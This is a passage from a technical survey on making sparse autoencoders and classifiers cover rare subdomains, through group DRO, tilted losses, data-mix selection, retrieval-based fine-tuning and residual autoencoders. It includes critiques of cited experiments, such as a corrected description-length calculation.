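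Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining the last layer had seemed to work even on held-out data as unbalanced as the training data. They first suspected that the way features cluster during training was responsible, but their measurements contradicted this. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in each stage of training, keeping the amount of data fixed. Last-layer retraining tended to help only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio. This fits the view that balance affects mainly the last layer, at least on these benchmarks.

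Balanced data are hardest to find for the groups that most need them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several correction methods on small image sets in which the misleading cue was almost as reliable in the validation data as in training. The validation data therefore had few minority examples, which made choosing between models and tuning them unreliable. The same problem arises when choosing or tuning a probe for a rare subdomain.

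In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) froze networks trained on CelebA and fitted new last layers on the ordinary, biased data, rather than on balanced data as is usual. The new layer reduced the group DRO network's worst-group accuracy from 86.3% to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% for average-loss training. When the new layer is fitted on balanced data instead, average-loss features do as well as group DRO's. Both results suggest that group DRO's gain is in the last layer.

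Deng and colleagues could change the features by adding a penalty that acts on them directly:

$$\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\|\mu_{c,1}-\mu_{c,0}\|^2}{d}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $d$ is the number of feature coordinates, and $\mu_{c,1}$ and $\mu_{c,0}$ are the average features of class $c$ with and without the misleading attribute. With this penalty added to group DRO, a last layer trained on biased data reached 64.1%, and the accuracy of a probe for the person's sex fell from 92.5% to 72.2%. This helps a classifier that should ignore sex, but it makes the representation less informative. An SAE meant to describe rare content instead needs the network to preserve differences between groups.

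### Why the classifier results do not settle the unsupervised case

In the classifier benchmarks, classifying the rare group mostly requires features that are also useful for common groups. Waterbirds rarely appear on land in the training images, but about a thousand images show them on water, and a beak looks the same against either background. Learning to recognize beaks therefore lowers the average loss. A rare subdomain such as crystallography may require features that hardly any other text uses. If the network lacks those features, the common data won't supply them, and retraining the last layer can't add them because it only reweights features the network already has.

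The benchmarks also have only two or three classes. Separating these takes only a few good directions, so a network can serve every group and still have features left over. An SAE, by contrast, has to reconstruct the whole activation vector from a limited number of latents, and the groups compete for atoms as described earlier. Evidence that group DRO leaves a classifier's features almost unchanged therefore doesn't show that it would leave a dictionary's atoms unchanged.

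Here too, poor performance on a group is weak evidence that the network lacks the relevant features, so researchers should probe it before retraining. A language model's own answers give a further clue. Claude could name the London boroughs for which its SAE had no latent, so retraining Claude would have been the wrong remedy.

### Contrastive learning as DRO over negatives

Contrastive learning, a popular way to train networks to learn features without labels, already contains a worst-case objective. It uses each example as an anchor and trains the network to move the anchor's features toward those of a positive, such as another crop of the same image, and away from those of the negatives, which are other examples drawn from the data.

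Let $s_+$ be the anchor's similarity to the positive and $s_j$ its similarity to the $j$-th of $n$ negatives. If the denominator of the loss contains only negatives, then multiplying the loss by the temperature $\tau$ and dropping a constant gives

$$-s_+ +\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n e^{s_j/\tau}\Big).$$

The second term is the tilted loss from earlier, with similarities in place of losses and a tilt of $t=1/\tau$. By the identity proved there, the whole expression equals

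$$\max_q\Big\{\sum_j q_j\,(s_j-s_+)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u)\Big\},$$

where $u$ gives every negative equal weight. The network thus trains against the most confusing mixture of negatives, and pays less for an extreme mixture when the temperature is low. *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) develops this reading and proves that contrastive learning is in effect DRO over distributions of negatives within a KL limit around the uniform one.

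For example, suppose one of 100 negatives has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and the rest have 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, that negative gets 3% of the weight, and the worst-case mixture has a KL divergence of 0.016 from uniform. At a temperature of 0.1, it gets 80%, and the divergence is 3.2. Lowering the temperature therefore enlarges the uncertainty set.

Some examples treated as negatives belong to the same class as the anchor. If the anchor is a dog, other dogs in the batch are the most similar negatives, and training pushes them away hardest. *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports that tuning the temperature alone can match methods designed to correct this sampling bias. But a large uncertainty set can make the problem worse. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, warns that the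 worst-case weights can amplify mislabelled negatives, and that estimates from a finite batch may be biased or unstable.

The best temperature may therefore differ between common and rare meanings. The data contain many examples of dogs but few of a rare animal. *Not All Semantics are Created Equal* (2023) bases a contrastive objective on DRO and uses it to set a temperature automatically for each example. As an illustration, suppose every anchor has a fixed KL limit of 0.5 and 100 negatives, each with a similarity of either 0.8 or 0.2. An anchor with ten negatives at 0.8 then gets a temperature of 0.28, and an anchor with only one gets 0.18. Training separates the rare meaning from its nearest neighbour more sharply than it separates the common meaning from its neighbours, which may well share that meaning.

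These objectives take the worst case over the negatives for a given anchor but still average the loss over anchors, so they are not group DRO. A subdomain that supplies 0.1% of the anchors still supplies 0.1% of the terms in the average.

### Topic CVaR and learned pretraining mixes

Language models can apply DRO to kinds of text directly. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, published in 2019, Oren and colleagues used a topic model to infer topics and then trained for the worst mixture of them. Their objective, topic CVaR, caps each topic's weight at $1/\alpha$ times its usual share $p_z$:

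$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q\in\Delta,\;q_z\le p_z/\alpha}\;\sum_z q_z\,\big(L_z(\theta)-b_z\big).$$

Topic CVaR applies CVaR to topics instead of single examples, so a few garbled sentences have less influence. The baseline $b_z$, the loss of a much simpler language model on topic $z$, corrects for topics whose wording is hard for any model to predict. Oren and colleagues trained on a mixture of Yelp reviews and news and tested on reviews alone. Topic CVaR lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training.

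Xie and colleagues applied group DRO to the choice of pretraining data in *DoReMi*, which appeared in 2023. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mix of domains.
2. Train a second small model by group DRO, using its excess loss over the reference in each domain and counting negative excesses as zero.
3. Average the domain weights over this second run.
4. Train the large model on average loss, with data sampled in those proportions.

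Weighting by excess loss, the second model's loss minus the reference model's, gives more weight to domains where the model can still improve. If the reference and the second model have losses of 3.50 and 3.55 on poetry and 1.00 and 1.20 on code, weighting by raw loss gives more weight to poetry, while weighting by excess loss gives more to code. But because the reference learned from the mixture and not from each domain alone, excess loss can differ from regret, the gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss. Suppose a rare domain has a floor of 2.0, and both models reach only 3.0 because it makes up so little of the mix. Its regret is 1.0, but its excess loss is zero, so it gets no extra weight and can remain as poorly modelled as it was in the reference.

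Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the data mix for a model with 8 billion. On the Pile, a collection of 22 text sources, perplexity improved in every domain. Average accuracy on downstream tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the model matched the accuracy of one trained on the default mix in 2.6 times fewer steps. Although the method is based on the worst-off group, it raised the share of general web pages from about 11% of the data to about 61% and cut the share of PubMed Central's biomedical articles from about 11% to less than 1%.

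Later work has questioned whether the minimax step is needed. *RegMix* (2024) trains hundreds of tiny models on different mixes and uses regression to predict the best one. It reports results as good as DoReMi's or better with a tenth of the compute. *Aioli* (2024) compares DoReMi and several other methods and finds that none consistently achieves better average test perplexity than sampling every domain equally often. Average perplexity is not worst-group loss, but equal sampling takes so little compute that any learned mix should have to beat it.

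A data mix that suits a language model can still be a bad choice for its SAE. The language model may learn biomedical vocabulary partly from web pages and need few specialist articles. An SAE trained on the same mix would then get few examples from those articles, and dedicating atoms to them would barely reduce its average loss, even if a probe could read their content from the activations.

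## Training a sparse autoencoder on a tilted loss

If a probe can detect a rare subdomain from the activations but not from the SAE's codes, one option is to change the SAE's training loss without changing the network. Muhamed and colleagues did this with the tilted loss, which gives more weight to examples with higher loss. They trained a small SAE from scratch and fine-tuned a larger one on physics-related text and toxic text. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no independent replication of their experiments, and no SAE or other sparse dictionary trained with explicit group DRO.

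### A small SAE on children's stories

The first experiment used TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter language model that writes simple children's stories. Muhamed and colleagues trained two SAEs with 64 latents on its seventh layer, one on average loss and one with a tilt of one billion, and compared them at an L0 of 16. Over five million tokens, the tilted SAE had a lower maximum error and a slightly higher average error. Its error on rare tokens was also lower and less variable.

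This is the trade-off that worst-case training should produce. But the setting is far from normal SAE practice. Each token activates a quarter of the dictionary, and with 64 latents, only a few concepts can each have their own.

The atoms of the tilted SAE were also more spread out.

| Measure | Average loss | Tilt of one billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine similarity between atoms | 0.043 | −0.010 |
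| Standard deviation of the similarities | 0.138 | 0.076 |
| Principal components that explain 90% of the variance among atoms | 21 | 40 |

Muhamed and colleagues interpret this as wider coverage of features. They may be right, since a direction that no atom covers can leave some token with a very high error, which is what the tilted loss penalises. But atoms that pointed in random directions would also have a mean similarity near zero and need many components, so we can't tell from the spread of the atoms whether they match features in the data.

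To see what the latents represent, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe the text that activates each one and score its diversity from 1 to 100. The tilted SAE had more latents at both ends of the scale. The researchers argue that the narrow latents specialise in rare concepts and the broad ones cover common and rare concepts together. Their main example of a narrow latent is weak. It fires on the word "an" when a story introduces something new, which is not a rare concept, and Claude scored it 65, within the 61 to 71 range of the four latents they list from the average-loss SAE.

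The tilted SAE's latents also fired more strongly, and each token's activation was concentrated on fewer of them. Muhamed and colleagues suggest using this for monitoring, by labeling the latents associated with rare concepts in advance and investigating whenever one fires strongly. Whether this works depends on how well a latent separates the rare concept from ordinary text. Stronger activations alone would not improve detection, because if every activation doubled, the alarm threshold would have to double too. Muhamed and colleagues report no rates of missed detections or false alarms.

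### Fine-tuning an SAE for Gemma

Training a large SAE from scratch takes a lot of compute, so the researchers started from an existing SAE for Google's Gemma 2B, which had 16,384 latents and was trained on general web text. They retrieved passages related to physics or toxicity from the same corpus and fine-tuned the SAE on them, using either the average loss or a tilted loss. They used tilts of 500 and one billion for both subjects, although the perplexity results for toxicity cover only 500. Because the average-loss version used the same retrieved text, the comparison separates the effect of the tilt from that of the data.

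Muhamed and colleagues measured coverage with the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's atom by the network's output matrix to find the tokens that the atom makes more likely. A token counted as covered if it was among the top ten for at least one latent. The 16,384 latents can therefore cover at most 163,840 tokens, and many latents may share the same tokens. They acknowledge that the measure also depends on whether the logit lens gives a correct interpretation of the latents. For example, a latent that responds to a physics concept may promote only common words such as "the".

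In the plots, rare tokens make up a larger share of the tilted SAEs' coverage than of the average-loss SAE's. The curves don't show how many rare tokens each SAE covers, because the researchers scaled every curve to end at one.

| SAE | Common tokens covered | Rare tokens covered | Rare share of covered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Tilted | 300 | 60 | 17% |

The tilted SAE covers fewer rare tokens but has the better curve. The researchers published unscaled coverage for the average-loss SAEs, where fine-tuning on retrieved text clearly increased coverage of rare tokens. The same plot for the tilted SAEs would show whether they cover more rare tokens or only fewer common ones.

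There is some reason to suspect the latter. Muhamed and colleagues note that the tilted physics SAE activated fewer latents overall on the physics test set, and suggest that many of its rare concepts may be absent from that set. The tilt may also have made some useful latents inactive.

They also compared how often each latent fired before and after fine-tuning. Average-loss fine-tuning mostly made latents fire more often on physics text. Tilting made many latents fire less often than in the original SAE, while the most active ones fired on a wider range of text. The researchers take the less frequent firing as evidence of specialisation in rare concepts and the wider range as evidence of broader recall. Both readings are plausible, but a latent can also fire less often because it has become less useful, and firing counts don't show what a latent responds to.

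In a more direct test of whether people could understand the latents, Claude wrote an explanation of a latent from the ten passages that activated it most, then used the explanation to predict which of ten other passages activated it. Five of these ten did, so a predictor that always answered yes would have an F1 score of 0.67. The tilted SAE scored higher than both the original SAE and the version fine-tuned on average loss, which was no easier to explain than the original.

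This is the clearest advantage of tilting in the Gemma experiments, but it concerns interpretability rather than coverage. Muhamed and colleagues attribute it to coarser latents, which are easier to describe. The tilted latents they list respond to zeros in scientific notation, to equations and symbols, and to punctuation such as commas. One can explain all of these accurately even if the autoencoder has learned no rare physics concepts.

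Finally, the researchers replaced Gemma's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured perplexity. The tilted SAEs were competitive with the average-loss version only at an L0 between 85 and 100 on physics and between 100 and 140 on toxicity. Outside these ranges, the tilted SAEs reconstructed worse. The physics range is narrow compared with the L0 range of 60 to 140 that the researchers used to compare data-selection methods, and a user who wants a sparser code would lose accuracy.

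### One token per batch

A tilt of one billion makes the tilted loss almost identical to the largest loss in the batch. If the batch has $N$ tokens and $M$ is the largest loss, then

$$M-\frac{\log N}{t}\;\le\;L_t\;\le\;M.$$

The lower limit holds because the worst token contributes $e^{tM}/N$ to the average inside the logarithm. With 4,096 tokens, the batch size in the Gemma experiments, $L_t$ is within 0.00000001 of the maximum at a tilt of one billion and within 0.017 at a tilt of 500. At a tilt of 500, a token whose loss is 0.02 below the maximum gets about 1/22,000 of the worst token's weight.

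The gradient therefore comes almost entirely from one token per batch, unless several have nearly equal losses. This assumes that the "data points" in the tilted loss are tokens, which is very likely because the researchers trained with SAELens, which, according to Decode Research's *training saes*, measures batch size in tokens. The physics fine-tuning processed about 4.1 million tokens in 1,000 steps, but at a tilt of one billion only about 1,000 of them would have determined how the dictionary changed.

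The coverage curves for toxicity coincide at tilts of 500 and one billion, as one would expect if a tilt of 500 already singles out the worst token. The curves for physics differ, so the two tilts may not be equivalent there.

At such tilts, the batch size becomes part of the objective. Training minimises the average of the batch maxima, and a larger batch has a more extreme maximum. Suppose that every token in a rare subdomain has a loss between the 95th and 99th percentiles, and that no other tokens do. In a random batch of 64 tokens, the subdomain supplies the worst token with probability

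$$0.99^{64}-0.95^{64}\approx 0.49.$$

The probability that a batch of 4,096 contains no token from the worst 1% of the data is about $10^{-18}$. A subdomain whose loss falls just below that worst 1% would therefore direct about half of the updates with a batch size of 64 and essentially none with 4,096. The TinyStories experiment used a batch size of 64, so its results may not carry over to the larger batches used for Gemma, even at the same tilt.

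A subdomain can therefore have a high mean loss and receive no weight, as in the earlier comparison between CVaR and group DRO. Muhamed and colleagues don't report the loss of the worst named group in any of the tilted experiments. The nearest result is the error on rare tokens in TinyStories, averaged over tokens of similar frequency. They suggest that a tilted SAE would reconstruct languages such as Swahili and Icelandic better, but they don't test this. They report a 12.5-point gain in worst-group accuracy on another dataset, Bias in Bios, but those SAEs were fine-tuned on average loss.

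### Do long activation vectors dominate?

Squared error grows with the square of the activation vector's length, so the token with the largest error in a batch may simply have a very long vector. Gao and colleagues found that activations at the first position in a text are generally more than ten times as long as those at other positions. Their SAEs reconstructed these first-position activations especially well relative to their length.

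First-position vectors might dominate a tilted loss even though the SAE reconstructs them accurately. Suppose an ordinary vector has length 1 and the SAE leaves 35% of its squared length unexplained, while a first-position vector has length 10 and the SAE leaves only 1% unexplained. The squared errors are 0.35 and 1.00, so the first-position vector gets nearly all the weight at a tilt of 500. If texts were cut into 128-token pieces, a batch of 4,096 vectors would have about 32 first-position vectors.

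These vectors may also contain little information about the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces their length to a few outlier coordinates and shows that the normalisation before each attention block turns different spike tokens into nearly the same vector. Such tokens often serve as attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention from other tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that they are typically uninformative, like the marker at the start of a text.

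Reconstructing an attention sink more accurately may be useful. Gao and colleagues found that, in layers where first-position activations had very large norms, replacing them with reconstructions hurt the network's predictions more than replacing activations at other positions. Tilting might therefore lower perplexity by improving the reconstruction of a few vectors that predictions throughout the text depend on, without adding any rare concept to the dictionary.

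Long activation vectors also cause problems at token positions after the first. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) divides tokens into quarters by the length of their centred activations and finds that a standard BatchTopK SAE fails on the longest quarter. Many of its latents respond to length instead of direction. By the paper's criterion, only 13.4% of the 64,450 live latents encode a direction. The paper's SAEs were trained on average loss, and a tilted loss on raw activations could give length even more influence.

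It is unclear whether this happened in the tilted experiments, because Muhamed and colleagues don't report which tokens received the weight. In TinyStories, the errors they plot lie between about 6 and 12, which suggests that no small set of tokens had errors many times larger than the rest. There is no comparable plot for Gemma. Recording the position, length and text of the highest-weighted token in each batch would show whether it happened, with almost no extra work.

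### The description-length argument

Muhamed and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that tilting makes latents more interpretable. It uses minimum description length, the principle that a better model allows a shorter description of the data. Their data contain $N_A$ examples from a common cluster and $N_B$ from a rare one, and each of $k$ latents is either on or off. If a latent is on with probability $p$, recording its state takes an average of

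$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per example. The total length of the codes is therefore $k\,[N_AH(p_A)+N_BH(p_B)]$.

They assume that tilting makes the common cluster's codes slightly less sparse and the rare cluster's codes much sparser. Tilting then shortens the description if

$$\frac{\text{fall in }H(p_B)}{\text{rise in }H(p_A)}>\frac{N_A}{N_B}.$$

The inequality is correct, but their numerical example doesn't satisfy it. The table gives the correct number of bits for one latent.

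| Cluster | Probability on, average loss | Probability on, tilted | Bits, average loss | Bits, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, 900 examples | 0.10 | 0.12 | 422.1 | 476.4 |
| Rare, 100 examples | 0.50 | 0.10 | 100.0 | 46.9 |
| Total | – | – | 522.1 | 523.3 |

Muhamed and colleagues give $H(0.1)-H(0.12)$ as −0.031 bits, but the correct value is −0.060 bits. Their claimed saving of 25.2 bits per latent is actually a loss of about 1.2 bits. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and, according to Muhamed and colleagues, in a conference collection in April 2025. The published version has the same error.

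Small changes to the example can reverse the sign of the result. If the common cluster's probability rose to 0.119 instead of 0.12, tilting would save 1.4 bits. The calculation also assumes that whoever decodes the data knows which cluster each example came from. With a single code for both clusters, tilting would save about 61 bits per latent, because the overall share of latents that are on falls from 14% to 11.8%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the activation probabilities the researchers chose, and the arithmetic error doesn't refute the idea.

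They don't derive these probabilities from the tilted loss. They reason that an SAE with poor atoms for the rare cluster activates many latents to compensate, and that better atoms would allow a sparser code. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) supports part of this, reporting that reconstruction error falls as single tokens become more common, although the pattern is weaker for pairs of tokens. But higher error doesn't necessarily mean more active latents.

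With an L1 penalty, activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. For an atom $d$ of length one, this requires $d\cdot x>\lambda/2$ when no other latent is active. Suppose the input has length one, its cosine similarity with every atom is at most 0.1, and $\lambda=0.3$. The best code then has no active latents, and the error is the whole input. Adding a suitable atom for the rare cluster would make the cluster's codes less sparse, contrary to the argument's assumption.

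For a TopK SAE, tilting can't change the number of active latents, because every input activates exactly $k$. For an L1 SAE, one could test the assumption by measuring L0 separately on common and rare text. Muhamed and colleagues instead compare the SAEs at the same overall L0.

Counting only the bits for the codes also leaves out the reconstruction error. An SAE whose latents never fire would need no bits under this measure, but its reconstruction would be the same for every input. A full description would include the information needed to correct the reconstruction, and a poor dictionary would make that part longer.

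### A recipe for tilted training

The published experiments support starting from an SAE trained on average loss and adjusting the sparsity penalty during training. The rest of the advice follows from the mathematics and ordinary SAE practice, and the complete recipe still needs testing.

The first step is to check the activations for outliers. In OSU NLP Group's *bird mae debugging*, a note on SAE training for another model, one extreme coordinate disrupted training until the researchers recorded activations after a normalisation layer. Removing first-position tokens may be enough if only their activation vectors are unusually long. Dividing all the activations by their average length makes losses comparable between layers but leaves the outliers as extreme as before. Dividing each vector by its own length removes outliers in length but also discards any information the length carries.

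Next, compute the tilted loss in a numerically stable way. In single precision, $e^a$ overflows when $a$ exceeds about 88.7, so at a tilt of 500 any loss above 0.18 is too large for the original formula. Subtracting the largest loss $M$ before taking exponentials avoids this:

$$L_t=M+\frac1t\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{t(\ell_i-M)}\right).$$

Every exponent is now zero or negative, and at least one term in the sum equals one. Muhamed and colleagues list numerical instability as a limitation of large tilts, along with slower convergence and the compute needed for the exponentials. The exponentials take little compute next to the SAE's matrix multiplications. Subtracting $M$ prevents overflow, but one token can still supply the whole gradient.

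To control that, choose the tilt by its effect on the weights. If $w_i$ is token $i$'s share of the weight, the effective number of tokens in the batch is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

This equals $N$ when all weights are equal and 1 when one token has all the weight. If the losses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, it is roughly $Ne^{-(ts)^2}$ in a large batch, as long as $ts$ isn't too large.

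| Tilt times standard deviation | Effective tokens in a batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 3,190 |
| 1 | 1,507 |
| 1.5 | 432 |
| 2 | 75 |

Real losses may have a longer upper tail, which would concentrate the weight on a few examples at a smaller tilt. A reasonable schedule would therefore start the tilt near zero, raise it slowly, and hold or lower it whenever $N_{\text{eff}}$ falls below a chosen minimum, such as 10% of the batch. The tilt should also rise as the losses shrink, to keep its effect the same.

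A smaller effective batch also makes the gradient noisier, but standard precautions help. Stevens recommends raising the learning rate gradually at the start, clipping gradients, and rescaling every atom to length one after each step. Stevens also removes the part of the gradient that would only change an atom's length, so that it doesn't distort Adam's running estimates.

L0 has to be controlled separately because Muhamed and colleagues tilted the whole loss, including the L1 penalty. At a very large tilt, the penalty acts directly only on the worst token, so sparsity on ordinary text can drift. This might explain why the tilted SAEs did well only in a narrow range of L0. They found that an adaptive penalty gave better control at extreme values and prevented latents from becoming inactive at low L0. This method raises $\lambda$ when L0 is above the target range and lowers it when L0 is below.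 One simple version checks L0 at regular intervals and changes $\lambda$ by 1% each time, so doubling $\lambda$ would take about 70 checks.

Tilting only the reconstruction error would make the sparsity penalty relatively weaker for heavily weighted tokens, as with group weights. A TopK SAE is simpler to use here because it fixes the number of active latents per token.

Several signs can reveal that training is going wrong.

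| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The loss becomes infinite or undefined | Overflow in the exponentials | Subtract the largest loss first |
| The effective number of tokens is near 1 | The tilt is too large for the spread of losses | Lower the tilt |
| First positions or garbled passages keep getting the most weight | Long vectors or corrupted data | Normalise the activations or clean the data |
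| L0 drifts or more latents stay inactive | Unsuitable sparsity penalty | Adjust $\lambda$ more gradually |
| The maximum loss falls but a rare subdomain's mean loss does not | The weight goes to difficult tokens elsewhere | Tilt the group losses |

The last response, applying the tilt to group means, requires labels but matches the aim much more closely. Each batch needs enough tokens from every group to estimate its mean. A subdomain that makes up 0.1% of the data would supply only about four of 4,096 randomly drawn tokens, so sampling a fixed number from each group would work better. At a large tilt, this approximates group DRO, which has not yet been tried on sparse dictionaries.

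## Covering a rare subdomain with other data or extra latents

Researchers can keep the average loss and either train on data in which the rare subdomain is common or add latents to represent what the existing dictionary misses. These methods have been more common for sparse dictionaries than tilting the loss, partly because most of them work without a group label for every training example.

### Fine-tuning on retrieved text

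A large corpus may contain millions of tokens from a rare subdomain, but finding them is difficult. Muhamed and colleagues start from a small seed of text, search the corpus for similar passages, and fine-tune a general SAE on what they find. For physics, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens from research papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of general web text. Fine-tuning used at most 4.1 million of these, so they didn't need to repeat any.

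They compared three ways of choosing passages. BM25, a standard keyword method, favours passages that share words with the seed, especially uncommon words. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the seed and each passage into vectors, then picks the passages with the highest cosine similarity. TracIn instead estimates how much training on a passage would help the SAE reconstruct the seed. If $z$ is the passage, $z'$ the seed and $w$ the SAE's parameters, a small gradient step on $z$ changes the loss on $z'$ as follows:

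$$L\big(z';\,w-\eta\nabla L(z;w)\big)\approx L(z';w)-\eta\,\nabla L(z;w)\cdot\nabla L(z';w).$$

The dot product on the right is the passage's score. Computing gradients for a whole corpus takes a lot of compute, so BM25 or dense retrieval first narrows the corpus to 1%. Passages with long activation vectors may also score higher. For a ReLU SAE without biases or an L1 penalty, doubling the length of the input vector quadruples the decoder's gradient, and therefore that part of the score, even though the passage is no more relevant.

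Muhamed and colleagues replaced Gemma 2B's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured perplexity. On physics papers, TracIn gave the best results regardless of which method did the first search. Dense retrieval alone was close behind, followed by BM25. An SAE fine-tuned on the whole web corpus did worst, so extra training doesn't explain the gains. BM25's results were much worse on physics text written as instructions and answers, probably because shared keywords don't reliably indicate shared content. Dense retrieval also did better than BM25 in the toxicity experiments, and TracIn improved the results slightly further.

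Training repeatedly on the seed improved results on physics papers but worsened them on the instruction data. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the SAE overfitted to the structure of the papers. If this run also lasted 1,000 steps, each seed token appeared about 445 times. Retrieval avoids this repetition, but the retrieved text tends to have the same gaps as the seed. A crystallography seed that covers only proteins will mostly retrieve text about proteins, and the SAE may still miss minerals.

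### The Bias in Bios case study

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether a specialised SAE is more useful for editing a classifier. They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies, and the task was to tell professors from nurses. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could separate them by gender alone. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

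The editing method, SHIFT, finds the SAE latents that most influence the classifier, removes those that represent gender, and optionally retrains the classifier on the same biased data. The classifier used activations from Pythia 70M, and general SAEs covered the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. To specialise these SAEs, the researchers retrieved 8 million tokens using only five biographies as the seed, then fine-tuned each SAE on those tokens for one pass. In a second experiment, they kept only the first 4,096 of each SAE's 32,768 latents before fine-tuning.

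| Classifier | Accuracy | Worst group | Accuracy, retrained | Worst group, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data, unedited | 61.9% | 24.4% | – | – |
| Edited with general SAEs | 88.5% | 76.0% | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Edited with specialised SAEs | 90.2% | 88.5% | 93.4% | 89.5% |
| Edited with general SAEs, cut to one eighth | 80.5% | 48.6% | 80.0% | 57.1% |
| Edited with specialised SAEs, cut to one eighth | 89.6% | 78.8% | 93.2% | 88.5% |
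| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | – | – |

The specialised SAEs raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points. The researchers trained them on average loss, so the gain is evidence for choosing better data, but not for or against worst-case objectives. Retraining the classifier reduced the advantage to half a point, so the full-size general SAEs were good enough when the classifier could be retrained.

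With the smaller dictionaries, the advantage was about 30 points before and after retraining. This fits the view that the choice of data matters most when latents are scarce. However, cutting seven eighths of a trained dictionary leaves the remaining latents badly matched to one another, and fine-tuning on any text might repair much of the damage. The published comparison doesn't include a cut SAE fine-tuned on general text, which would show how much of the 30 points comes from specialisation.

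The experiment also used information that the task assumes is unavailable. In SHIFT, a person normally judges which latents represent gender. Muhamed and colleagues instead ranked latents by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced data, tried removing between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on a development set. Someone with enough balanced, labelled biographies could train a classifier on them directly, which gave 91.9% accuracy on the worst group.

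Choosing latents may need few labels, though. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues muted the 1% of latents most correlated with a misleading cue in image classifiers. With 25 labelled images per group, this raised a ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on skin lesions from 33.5% to 74.9%. Retraining the last layer with DFR reached only 20.6% with the same labels, and needed 200 labelled images per group to reach 73.0%. The advantage depends on the network, however. DFR did better for AlexNet on Waterbirds, reaching 58.4% compared with 41.2% for muting latents.

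### Can deleting words do the same job?

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the task is too easy to show that SAEs are useful. The original SHIFT experiment removed 55 latents from general SAEs and reached 76% accuracy on the worst group. Removing only the ten latents that belong to the SAE on the embedding layer, where the network has not yet combined information from different words, gave 72.3%, while removing only the other 45 gave 58.5%.

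The post also describes a method that needs no SAE. Its author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text. With Pythia's first layer, the classifier reached 89.2% on the worst group, almost the same as the best result with specialised SAEs. It did worse on the fourth layer, which the original experiment used, with an overall accuracy of 86.5% instead of 93.7%.

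Sam Marks, who helped develop SHIFT, accepts that the task was easier than expected and is now less confident that the method will work on harder ones. He still defends the underlying idea because, once people know about a misleading cue, SHIFT could in principle remove it without labelled data that separates the cue from the correct answer, which few other techniques can do. This defence of SHIFT is reasonable, but it applies less well to the specialised SAEs here, because balanced labels determined which latents to remove.

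"He" and "she" are among the most common words in English, so an SAE that represents them well may still cover rare concepts poorly. The physics experiments are more relevant to coverage, although their improvements are less striking.

### A second autoencoder for the errors

Fine-tuning changes atoms that other text uses. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by freezing the general SAE and training a small second one, the residual SAE, to predict its errors. If the general SAE reconstructs an activation $x$ as $\hat x$, the residual SAE takes $x$ as input and is trained with the ordinary SAE loss to predict $e=x-\hat x$. Adding its prediction $\hat e$ to $\hat x$ gives the final reconstruction. The residual SAE's decoder has no bias, so it adds nothing when none of its latents fire.

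The main experiments used a general SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on educational web text. Each residual SAE had 1,024 latents, with an average of five active per token during training. Koriagin and colleagues trained each one on a billion tokens of chemistry text, Russian text or UN debates, and compared this method with three alternatives that used the same number of training tokens. One added 1,024 new latents to the general SAE and trained only those. Another, called stitching, fine-tuned the whole general SAE and copied the 1,024 latents that had changed most back into the original. The third used the fine-tuned SAE itself. The table gives the share of variance explained. For general text, it shows the range across the three adaptations.

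| Method | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE | 0.571 | 0.455 | 0.693 | 0.719 |
| Residual SAE | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.774 | 0.717–0.719 |
| New latents in the general SAE | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.774 | 0.708–0.716 |
| Stitching | 0.590 | 0.505 | 0.703 | 0.702–0.719 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.837 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.448–0.517 |

Full fine-tuning performed far better than the other methods on the chosen domain but far worse on everything else. On general text, the fine-tuned SAE activated up to 95 latents per token, compared with 50 before fine-tuning, yet explained much less. Koriagin and colleagues tried shorter fine-tuning and mixing in general text, but the residual SAE still offered a better compromise.

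The fully fine-tuned SAE also gives a rough estimate of each domain's floor. Subtracting this floor from the general SAE's unexplained variance gives a regret of 0.27 for chemistry, 0.37 for Russian and 0.16 for UN debates. The residual SAE reduces these to 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, removing between half and three quarters of the regret. It uses about five more active latents per token and performs almost as well on general text.

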